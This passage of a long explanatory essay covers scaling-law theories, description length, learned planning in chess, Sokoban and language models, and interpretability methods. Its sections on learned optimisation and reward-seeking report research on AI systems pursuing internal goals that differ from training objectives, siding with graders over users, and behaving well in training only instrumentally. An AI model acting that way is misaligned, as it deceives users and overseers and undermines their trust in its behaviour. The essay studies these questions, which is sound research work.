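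The predictions fit language less well. At the threshold α is 1, so the exponent should be up to 1 for parameters and 0.5 for data, well above the values for Chinchilla. Brill suggests that a network's effective capacity might grow with its width rather than its parameter count, which would lower the parameter figure from 1 to 0.39. For data, Brill takes the gap to mean that language models could still become more efficient. That could be true, but a theory is difficult to refute if its wrong predictions can be blamed on the networks. With α = 1, the six largest clusters would also contain about 90 percent of the data, which doesn't seem much like the long tail of skills that the quanta model was meant to explain.

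### Skills that need other skills

The assumption that quanta are independent is the easiest to give up. A network can learn to compute x⁸ much more easily once it can square a number, because it can then square three times. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build this kind of dependence into the theory. In their version, a network tends to learn next whichever available skill has the highest ratio of *demand* to *conditional complexity*. Demand is the share of examples that need the skill, and conditional complexity is how hard it is to learn given the skills already in place.

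In an experiment on parity problems arranged in a tree, where the answer to one problem depends on the answer to its parent, the order in which networks learned the problems changed with the data. When the networks saw dependent problems about as often as their parents, they learned the parents first. When dependent problems were five times as common, the networks mostly learned those first, apparently by a direct route that didn't reuse the parent. Networks can therefore learn the same set of functions by reusing shared parts or by learning more of them directly.

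A tree of skills also gives a different explanation for the power law. Suppose each level has twice as many skills as the one above, and each skill is needed a quarter as often. After learning d levels, a network has about 2^d skills, and the share of uses it still can't handle is about 1/2^d. The loss is then inversely proportional to the number of skills, which is a power law, even though the number of skills and their frequency both change exponentially with depth.

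Minniti and colleagues also drop the assumption that all skills need the same number of parameters. If the parameters needed for skill k grow as k^δ, the exponent for parameters becomes α/(1 + δ). With α = 0.105, chosen to match the data exponent of 0.095, setting δ to 0.38 removes the mismatch in the 2020 figures. But the millionth skill would then need about 190 times as many parameters as the first. If rare skills were mostly combinations of common ones and needed few extra parameters, δ would be negative and the mismatch would get worse. So either reuse reduces the parameters needed by less than the tree suggests or, more likely, exponents fitted without a floor are too unreliable to interpret this closely.

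So far the evidence comes from tasks with a known structure, and nobody has tested the theory on natural language. In the parity trees, the fitted exponents were within 6 percent of the predictions for parameters and within 27 percent for data.

### Power laws without a power law in the data

Every version of the quanta model starts from an uneven distribution of skills. Barkeshli and colleagues removed the unevenness and still got a power law. They made a random network of 8,192 points and 53,292 links, about 13 neighbours per point, and generated sequences by walking from point to point at random. They then trained small transformers to predict the next point. In such walks, all points are about equally common, and so are all links. The influence of earlier steps also decays exponentially, not as a power law.

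The loss nevertheless fell as a power law above a floor, with an exponent of about 1.0 for parameters and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted about 7 times worse for parameters and 24 times worse for data. A power law of some kind is expected for data, because larger samples give more accurate estimates. For example, a program that only counts how often each point follows each other point makes errors that shrink as 1/D.

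These exponents are much larger than those for language, so the result doesn't show that the structure of language is irrelevant. Barkeshli and colleagues moved towards real text in stages. With the same kind of transformer, the exponent for parameters was 0.98 on text generated from the frequencies of word pairs, 0.55 on text written by a one-layer language model, and about 0.50 on both text from a two-layer model and real web pages. Something in richer text makes the loss fall more slowly, but the power law alone doesn't show what. Barkeshli and colleagues also warn that their exponents change with the range of sizes included in the fit. They suggest that perfect training at every size might remove the power law in parameters, because training often fails to find solutions that small networks have room for.

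They think the manifold explanation doesn't apply here because their sequences consist of separate symbols with no obvious surface. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because Sharma and Kaplan locate the surface in the network's activations, and text also consists of separate symbols.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have the most successful prediction for language so far, and it involves neither quanta nor a manifold. They argue that more data mainly lets a model use words from further back, because the influence of distant words is faint and a small sample hides it in noise. The calculation goes as follows:

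1. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β.
2. The sampling noise in a text of D tokens falls as D^−1/2.
3. A model can therefore use tokens up to a distance n* at which the two are equal, so n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).
4. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its limit as n^−γ.
5. Putting n* into step 4 gives a loss above the floor that falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

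For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. With these values, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the excess loss by 20 percent. The predicted exponent of the loss curve is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Both predictions agreed, within the margins of error, with the loss curves of networks they trained on different amounts of each text.

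The formula has no parameters fitted to those curves, which makes this a much stricter test than the others. However, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from how the losses of trained networks fall as the context gets longer, so the prediction doesn't come entirely from the text. Different kinds of network gave nearly the same γ, so it probably does describe the text. The experiments cover contexts of a few tens of tokens, while current models use hundreds of thousands.

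The theory can't explain the random walks, whose correlations don't follow a power law. There may be several ways to get a power law, one of which dominates in ordinary text.

### A list and a rule can have the same curve

The random walks follow a list of links between points. Specifying which of the 33.5 million possible pairs are linked takes about 570,000 bits, and no rule shortens the list. All the links are about equally common, so the list has no long tail. A power law in the loss therefore doesn't prove that a target has many rare parts.

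The loss curve doesn't prove that a task is a list of unrelated problems. In multitask sparse parity, each problem depends on three of 100 input bits. Specifying which three takes 17.3 bits, so specifying all 500 problems takes about 8,650 bits if the choices are truly random. But a computer normally makes such choices with a pseudorandom generator started from a short seed. A program of perhaps a few thousand bits, most of it the generator, could then print every triple, and adding more problems would hardly lengthen it. The networks can't discover the generator, so they learn the problems one at a time, and their loss curve is the same as it would be if the choices were truly random.

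Language could contain a more useful kind of hidden rule, such as the nested rules of a grammar. Cagnetta and colleagues note that sentences generated by such rules can have correlations that fall as a power law with distance. A grammar with a fixed number of rules can therefore produce a long, slow decline in loss, as the network learns dependencies over longer and longer distances.

Quanta can also be parts of a short program. Minniti and colleagues wrote a short program that spells out numbers in English, such as 346 as "three hundred forty six", and divided it into 20 quanta with 25 connections between them. An ordinary transformer trained on 300 numbers got 84.9 percent of new ones right and had particular trouble with zeros in the middle, as in 3,002. When the researchers also trained it to match the intermediate results of a network built from the program, it got 94.7 percent right.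 The short program covers all the skills that the first transformer lacked, although counting those skills separately would have given a list of special cases.

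## Planning and goal pursuit: a compact part on top of long-tailed knowledge?

A short program for planning might replace a long list of the right action for every situation, much as the program that spells out numbers replaces a long list. A planner chooses its actions by *search*. It predicts the outcome of each available action, scores the outcomes, and picks the action whose outcome scores best. The hypothesis is that this procedure is short even if the knowledge it uses takes a long description.

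Search that stops after a fixed number of steps takes five lines of Python:

```
def value(s, d):
  if d == 0 or not actions(s): return evaluate(s)
  return max(value(result(s, a), d-1) for a in actions(s))
def choose(s, d):
  return max(actions(s), key=lambda a: value(result(s, a), d-1))
```

Here s is the current situation and d is the number of steps to look ahead. The program has about 210 characters, or 1,700 bits, but it calls three functions it doesn't define. `actions` lists the available actions and `result` predicts what each one does. Together they make up the *world model*. `evaluate` scores a situation, so it has to contain the goal. Because the search usually stops before reaching the goal, `evaluate` also has to estimate how promising an unfinished situation is.

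| Task | World model | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets | short: a few rules about walls and boxes | short if the search reaches the solution |
| Chess | short: the rules of the game | short for checkmate, long for an unfinished game |
| Cooking dinner for guests | long: facts about food, kitchens and people | long: what each guest likes or can't eat |

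A time limit tends to make a planner's evaluation function longer. With four possible moves at each step, looking ten steps ahead means checking about a million sequences, and looking twenty steps ahead means about a trillion. A planner that doesn't have time to check that many has to stop earlier and judge unfinished situations better.

### When search is the shorter description

Suppose a task has N situations and storing the right response to each takes r bits. Search gives the shorter description if

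N × r > bits for search + bits for evaluation + bits for the world model

The last term drops out if the learner already needs the world model for something else, such as prediction.

A maze is a simple example. If a maze has 100 junctions where the path goes left or right, the route takes 100 bits to store. Suppose a program that can solve any maze, given its map, takes 2,000 bits. For one maze, storing the route takes fewer bits. At 20 mazes the two methods take the same number, and for 1,000 mazes the program is one-fiftieth the length of the list of routes. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the program can be shorter even for a single maze, if that maze is long and complicated. A learner that strongly prefers short programs might then learn a program that solves every maze, even though it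 trained on only one.

Search should be compared with the shortest set of heuristics that does equally well, not just with a list of routes. For example, keeping one hand on the wall gets a walker through any maze whose walls are all connected, and that rule is shorter than a search program. For most natural tasks, nobody knows how long the shortest set of heuristics is.

### Why varied environments might favour search

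Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is one such search, over a network's weights. They asked when training would produce a network that is also an optimiser, partly because the network's internal objective might differ from the training objective.

They measure the work of optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend on N environments. It can spend them on tuning responses to each environment, or on building a network that does x bits of search whenever it runs. If building that network costs f(x) bits, each environment gets

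(P − f(x))/N + x

Only the first term is divided by N, because training has to spread its tuning across all the environments, whereas the network can apply all its search to whichever environment it is in.

To see the effect, suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is 100x². The best division is then:

| Environments | Bits per environment from tuning | Bits per environment from search | Total without any search |
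|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With ten environments, search is hardly worth building. With 2,000, it is worth the whole budget.

The weak point is the assumption that every environment needs a completely different policy. If 2,000 environments share 50 habits, training can tune those 50 habits, and the case for search is much weaker. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

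They also describe conditions that work against search. A limit on running time favours heuristics worked out in advance. Training changes weights gradually, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place. They conjecture that the smallest circuit for a problem can't be an optimiser. Search is easier, however, for a network that can store intermediate results and reuse its weights, because it can run the same search step repeatedly.

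### Habits and long lists of goals

According to *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, training instead produces a collection of "shards", each of which influences behaviour in the kinds of situation that formed it. When an action earns a reward, training strengthens whatever computation led to it in that context. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an example credited to Turner, in which a robot runs a particular grabbing routine whenever its trash detector fires near the centre of its view. The robot clears up trash without necessarily representing a clean room as its goal.

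A large set of such triggers is a bag of heuristics for goals. But shard theory doesn't rule out planning, because several shards can influence the same planner. A child might plan a trip to the kitchen because of one shard and a trip to a friend's house because of another, using the same knowledge of the neighbourhood. A short planner would then serve a long list of goals.

In 2024, Pope and Nora Belrose criticised a related type of reasoning called a *counting argument*. It holds that many goals would lead an AI system to behave well in training only as a means to something else, while few would lead it to behave well for the intended reasons, so training would probably produce a goal of the first kind. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning implies that networks will never generalise. For instance, the network trained on addition modulo 113 had not seen about 8,938 of the pairs.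 Only one of the 113^8,938 ways to fill in those answers is right, yet training produced it.

Counting possibilities therefore proves little unless we know which of them training favours. The break-even argument is stronger on this point because it gives a reason for favouring search, which is that search can be shorter. But it works only if training favours short descriptions, and training sometimes fails to find short solutions that exist. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate part that holds its goal. If they are right, nobody could replace `evaluate` in a real network as a programmer could in the five lines of Python.

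The evaluation might be long even with a perfect planner, because human values may themselves be long-tailed. Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen also wants it to leave the cat alone, keep quiet at night and not throw away a chipped bowl that belonged to a grandmother. Ten thousand such considerations at 50 bits each would take 500,000 bits, about 300 times as much as the search program. General principles would shorten the list, but nobody knows by how much. A planner could instead have a short goal that refers to its knowledge, such as "do what the owner would approve of", but the list would then be in the world model.

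### Looking ahead inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies whether Leela Chess Zero's network looks ahead by itself when its search program is switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the board's 64 squares.

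They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chose the knight move only because it resembled good knight moves, h4 should have little effect on that choice.

To test this, the researchers used activation patching on one square at a time, replacing its activations with those from a slightly changed board that had a different best move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the changed square and the square where the first move lands, patching the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

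The researchers also found parts of the mechanism:

- One attention head often moves information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.
- Of the 360 attention heads, 78 follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In 60 percent of the puzzles tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 when the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square.
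- A simple formula applied to the network's activity identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of formula reached only 15 percent on a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose its current one, but it doesn't show a general search procedure. Jenner and colleagues studied a single line of play in each position and did not test whether the network compares several. They also selected hard positions that the network got right. In 83 percent of these positions, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other positions.

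*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned preferences override look-ahead when the network chooses a move. The look-ahead mechanism is part of a network that also holds a great deal of other chess knowledge, and nobody has measured how many of the 109 million parameters the mechanism needs.

### Plans in Sokoban and in poems

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that is closer to the five-line program, because it has a loop. The network plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. A player can push boxes but not pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. The network learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and its designers gave it no planning program or model of the game. It applies the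 same small filters at every square and runs its three layers three times before each move.

Bush and colleagues could read a plan from the network's activity. For each square, a linear formula predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves at the start, its plans became more accurate.

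They then built 200 levels in which the player could take either a short or a long path, and edited the network's activity so that its plan used the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the network took the long path in 90 to 99 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent for random edits of the same size. Changing the route of a box was harder, and worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random edits.

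Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues partly reverse-engineered a network of the same design in 2025. They found filters that extend a path from one square to the next in either direction, which do the job of `result` in the Python program. The strength of the activity along a path acts as a score that determines which competing path survives. Unlike a textbook search, which considers whole boards, the network plans for each box separately.

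The Sokoban mechanism is the most general of those found so far. Bush and colleagues saw it form plans on levels with extra boxes and with walls that appeared during play. They also found evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a network of a different type. It is not known whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment. Sokoban is also a favourable case, because its rules and goal are short. The experiments show that training can find a compact search procedure, but they don't test whether such a procedure can work with a long list of facts.

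Language models do have such a list. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Components for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

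The model was therefore choosing the line's last word from its large vocabulary and writing towards it. This planning is limited, since it covers one line of verse and doesn't require comparing long sequences of actions. The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism to plan a proof or a journey.

### Thirteen parameters on top of billions

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence. It describes teaching a language model to reason by training just 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 208 bits, far less than the five lines of Python.

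Yuchen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found a similar simplicity in ordinary reinforcement learning. Training changes large tables of weights. The researchers approximated the change to each table as one column of numbers multiplied by one row. These approximations alone recovered over 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that is 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The result held across 13 language models and 10 training methods. The researchers could also predict the final change from an early stretch of training, which kept more than 96 percent of the performance and made training up to 2.5 times as fast.

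These results measure only the length of an addition to a large model. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits before the 208-bit addition. The instruction "think step by step" can also improve a model's answers, and it takes only 144 bits. Those 144 bits don't include everything needed for reasoning, because the instruction works only on a model that can already follow it.

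The base model could contain a compact reasoning procedure that it seldom uses, or thousands of partial rules for different kinds of problem. A small change could make it use either more often. In the chess experiments, extra self-play without search similarly seemed to reorder moves that were already among the network's candidates. These experiments do not measure the length of a reasoning procedure, which would require separating it from the rest of the base model.

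### Varied training and the pursuit of reward

Reinforcement learning may also affect what a model pursues. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines *reward-seeking* as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and then acting on that reasoning. This is different from exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which a program can do without any concept of reward, for example by spinning a boat in circles to collect points. A reward-seeking model might avoid cheating on a programming task because it expects the grader to notice.

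Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that seeking reward is a simple goal, which is part of why training could plausibly produce it. A model trained on text about AI training already has the concepts this goal requires, so specifying the goal could take few additional bits. Specifying a separate habit for every environment would take many more.

So far the evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.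 The two models differ in many ways, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking.

The variety of the training could be one of the things that matter. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple model in which the expected reward in each environment is

p × s + (1 − p) × l

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on local habits. Training increases p if s is greater than l, but it also raises l by improving the habits, which can close the gap. If reasoning about reward transfers between environments and the habits don't, adding environments speeds up p's growth more than l's. Beyond a certain number of environments, reward-seeking dominates. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this requires.

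The result depends on those assumptions, in particular that reasoning about reward gives better results than the untrained habits, at least on average. A model could also do well without such reasoning by memorising good actions for every environment, as a learner can memorise the routes through a small set of mazes.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. The team checked it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

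The reason is similar to the one in Hubinger and colleagues' formula. Suppose a developer can do at most a million practice runs, split evenly across environments. A habit that works in only one environment gets 100,000 runs of practice if there are ten environments, but only 100 if there are 10,000. A strategy that works everywhere gets a million in both cases.

Careful reasoning and following instructions also work across environments, so variety alone doesn't determine which general strategy will spread. A general strategy also wouldn't make the whole system short. A model that seeks reward still needs the same long-tailed knowledge as a model with any other goal, because it has to work out what each grader rewards and how to do each task.

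## What would show that no short description exists

The claim that a planner needs long-tailed knowledge depends partly on nobody having found a shorter description of that knowledge. It is easier to prove that a short description exists than to prove that none does. A 60-character program for modular addition proves that the addition table has a short description. Proving that a target has no 1,000-bit description would require ruling out about 10³⁰¹ programs, some of which run forever, and watching them run isn't enough to tell whether they will eventually print anything.

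### A limit on proof

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose someone had a 100,000-bit program that could. They could add a few lines that go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The combined program would be only slightly longer than 100,000 bits, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

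In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin applied the same trick to proofs. A *formal system* is a fixed set of axioms and rules of deduction, and a computer can check any proof in it. A program can therefore search through all possible proofs until it finds one that a particular string has a complexity above L bits, and print that string. The program contains only the axioms and rules, a proof checker and the number L. If these take 100,000 bits and L is a million, a 100,000-bit program would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. So a system that proves only true statements contains no proof that a particular string has a complexity above a million bits.

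Standard set theory covers nearly all of mathematics, and a proof checker for it takes a few hundred lines of code, so the longest description the theory can prove a string needs is well below a million bits. Ten million birthdays take about 85 million bits to list. Almost none of the possible lists can be compressed much, but nobody can prove within set theory that a particular one needs even a million bits.

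Chaitin's limit concerns programs with unlimited running time. Whether a target is irreducibly long-tailed depends on its shortest usable description, meaning one that runs within a time limit, and the limit makes the length of that description computable in principle. A computer could run every program shorter than the best one known, stop each at the time limit, and check its output. This search is hopeless in practice because there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and testing a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

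### Twenty bytes from a clock

A short description can stay hidden for decades even when it is easy to run. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each curve depends on a *seed*, which the National Security Agency had supplied without explanation. The seed for the curve P-256 is 20 bytes long, starts with C49D3608 and looks random.

According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the most popular theory was that an agency employee had made the seeds by scrambling a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateurs looked for the phrase without success. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*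 (2026) by rewriting the procedure. The seed for P-256 is the 1,842nd block of 20 bytes that the generator produces when started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

The clock reading takes 30 bits and the block number 11, so together they replace 160 bits with 41. A Python version of the generator takes about 800 bits, so for this one seed the new description is longer than the old one. But Valsorda lists ten published seeds that come from six clock readings. Listing them directly takes 1,600 bits, while the readings, the block numbers and the generator take about 1,100.

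Even a single match rules out coincidence. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, so trying the first 10,000 blocks for every second means testing about 6 × 10¹¹ strings. The chance that a random 160-bit seed is among them is less than one in 10³⁶.

An ordinary computer could have done that search years ago. People missed the answer because they were searching English sentences. Their failure was decent evidence that no obvious joke produces the seeds, but very weak evidence that the seeds have no short description. The orbit experiments had the same problem, since whether researchers recovered Newton's law depended on what they had assumed about its form.

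The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the agency published. Valsorda found no good explanation for which ones the agency skipped, so for now a full description has to list them as exceptions.

### Reading a description length from a loss curve

Researchers can't measure the shortest description of a natural task, but they can measure the descriptions that particular learners find. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes one method, *prequential coding*. Alice and Bob both have the inputs, the training code and identical untrained networks, and Alice wants to send Bob the outputs.

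1. Alice encodes the first output using the network's probabilities, which costs −log₂ P bits for an output of probability P.
2. Bob decodes it, and both train their networks on it in the same way.
3. They repeat this for every output, with a network that predicts better as it learns.

Alice never sends the weights, because Bob's training reproduces them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits the total cost into what the final network would have paid and the excess paid while it was still learning. The excess is an estimate of the length of the model. For example, suppose a network learns to answer 16,000 yes-or-no questions:

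| Answers in the block | Average loss in bits | Bits sent | Bits above the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 700 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 800 | 400 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 1,600 | 0 |
| **16,000** | | **5,100** | **1,900** |

Without a model, the answers would take 16,000 bits. With the network, they take 5,100, of which 3,200 (16,000 × 0.2) are for what it never learns to predict. The other 1,900 are the estimate of what it learned. Finzi and colleagues use the same area under the loss curve as a quick estimate of epiplexity.

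The total of 5,100 bits, plus the training code, is a true upper bound, because Bob can recover the answers from it. The meaning of the 1,900-bit excess was less clear until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that, apart from a correction term, the excess is at least as large as one kind of description length for the trained weights. This length is the logarithm of how many times more likely training is to produce those weights when it has the outputs than when it has only the inputs. It is therefore zero for weights that training would produce whatever the outputs were, even though a program that printed them might be very long.

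Prequential coding can also greatly overestimate the length of a short rule. Suppose a learner does no better than guessing until it has seen 30 percent of the table for addition modulo 113, and then knows the rule. By that point Alice has sent about 26,000 bits, more than fifty times the length of the Python program. The trend is more informative than the total, because the total stops growing at 26,000 bits for addition but keeps rising to 87,000 for a random table.

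### Training for a short description

If ordinary training misses short solutions, researchers can try to reward shortness directly. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) did this for six small formal languages, such as strings of matched brackets, in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They minimised the two-part code, counting the bits needed to write down every unit, connection and weight of a network.

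Encoding weights as fractions gives 0.1 a short code (1/10) and 0.02234 a long one (1,117/50,000). The usual penalties favour the second weight because it is smaller. A network can store a lot of memorized data in the later digits of small weights, and those digits make the fraction code longer.

Each search started from a network that already solved the task, changed it at random, and kept the changes that improved the score. The table compares the two-part code with L2, a standard penalty on the squared weights. The percentages show how far the loss on test strings was above the best possible.

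| Language | Starting network | After the two-part code | After L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched brackets of one kind | 113 bits | 113 bits, 0.1% | 1,140 bits, 10.7% |
| Nested sums | 967 bits | 431 bits, −0.4% | 1,200 bits, 1.4% |
| Toy English | 870 bits | 414 bits, 2.0% | 1,330 bits, 21.0% |

(A loss can fall slightly below the optimum because the test contains only strings up to a certain length.)

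With L2, the search abandoned correct networks for longer ones that fitted the training strings better. With the two-part code, it kept the bracket network and halved the length of the hand-built network for nested sums. So even someone who knows the rule may use twice as many bits as necessary to write it down. The toy English network got shorter partly by losing accuracy, assigning zero probability to some continuations that the language allows.

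The searches started from correct networks, so these results show that compact solutions score better on the objective, without showing that training can find them. Similar searches had discovered the networks for the simpler languages, but not those for nested sums and toy English. Because the length of a fraction jumps as the weight changes, the method also can't use gradient descent, the standard way to train large networks, and nobody can yet run this test on a language model.

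### Turning networks into programs and proofs

Another approach is to train a network in the ordinary way and then rewrite it as code. In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues automated this for small recurrent networks and obtained working Python programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. Each success proves that a short program exists. The other 30 tasks also have short programs, so failing to find one this way is only weak evidence that none exists.

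*Compact proofs* are accuracy guarantees like those that Wu and colleagues obtained for some networks trained on S₅. They test an explanation by whether it saves work compared with checking every input. A proof about a list of unrelated facts would save no work, because it would have to treat each fact separately. But a missing proof is again ambiguous, because Wu and colleagues could guarantee nothing for many accurate networks. Most natural tasks also lack the formal statement of the right answers that a proof would need.

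*Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It looks for simple components, only a few of which matter for any one input. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research proposed a version that aims to minimise the length of the description needed for each input, and tested it on toy networks. But a network that stores a long list could still have a short description for each input, just as looking up one telephone number takes one entry however long the directory is. A better test would count how many different components appear as the range of inputs grows.

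All these methods need controls. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that several popular techniques produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a supposed bag of heuristics, one alternative is a single formula that generates all the heuristics, like the waves behind many of the arithmetic neurons.

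### What each side should expect

If a target is compact, its measured description length should level off as researchers add data or widen the range of inputs. Accuracy should also rise suddenly on many kinds of input at once, including kinds that were not in the training data. If the target is long-tailed, the description should keep growing gradually as researchers add data, as in the quanta model, and each addition to it should help with only a few cases.

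Several results would fit both views:

- A description can level off because the learner has reached the end of a list, such as the random links that Barkeshli and colleagues used. A learner that has run out of parameters also stops adding to its description.
- A description can keep growing because the learner can't find the rule that generates the items, as with parity problems chosen by a pseudorandom generator.
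- A sudden improvement can come from one quantum in a long list, unless it extends to many unrelated kinds of input.
- A learner can fail on new kinds of input even though a short algorithm exists, as networks do with longer sums.

The case for a long tail gets stronger when very different learners, with more computation and better methods, all still need about the same number of bits per item. Li's test of obscure facts comes close to this, since newer models needed as many parameters as older ones. How the data arose can be even better evidence. Nobody assigns birthdays by applying a formula to names, so there is little reason to expect such a formula to exist. The curve seeds had probably come from a computer, which was a good reason to keep looking for a short description. Language and vision fall between these cases, because grammar and geometry generate part of the data, while history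 and biology supply names, idioms and species that may have no short description.

### Explaining a whole network

A complete explanation of a large network would at least show what one successful learner uses. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this is more feasible than most researchers had thought. They had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

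In an essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A job can look like a mixture because it grew in stages. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

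Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested related claims on another model. Silencing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in its specialised "expert" layers raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Simulating a silenced neuron from a written description undid 73 percent of the damage that such a simulation could repair. These tests covered strong activations, which the descriptions fit best. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that the explanations need testing on unusual inputs, such as gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

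Larger models seem to need more neurons for each prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9 percent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, though the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. In the Granite family, which covers a narrower range of sizes, the number rose only 1.4-fold. This is some evidence that explanations get longer as models improve, but it measures the neurons active on one token, not the length of a description of the whole model.

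Knowing what each neuron responds to is also only part of an explanation. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) summarises work which found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, but that models spread single facts over many neurons. A complete explanation would have to describe these combinations of neurons as well as the individual neurons.

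Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining networks, which had proved difficult, towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. The change at Anthropic is weak evidence that networks have no short explanation, because many of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. For example, models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and researchers need to investigate misbehaviour now.

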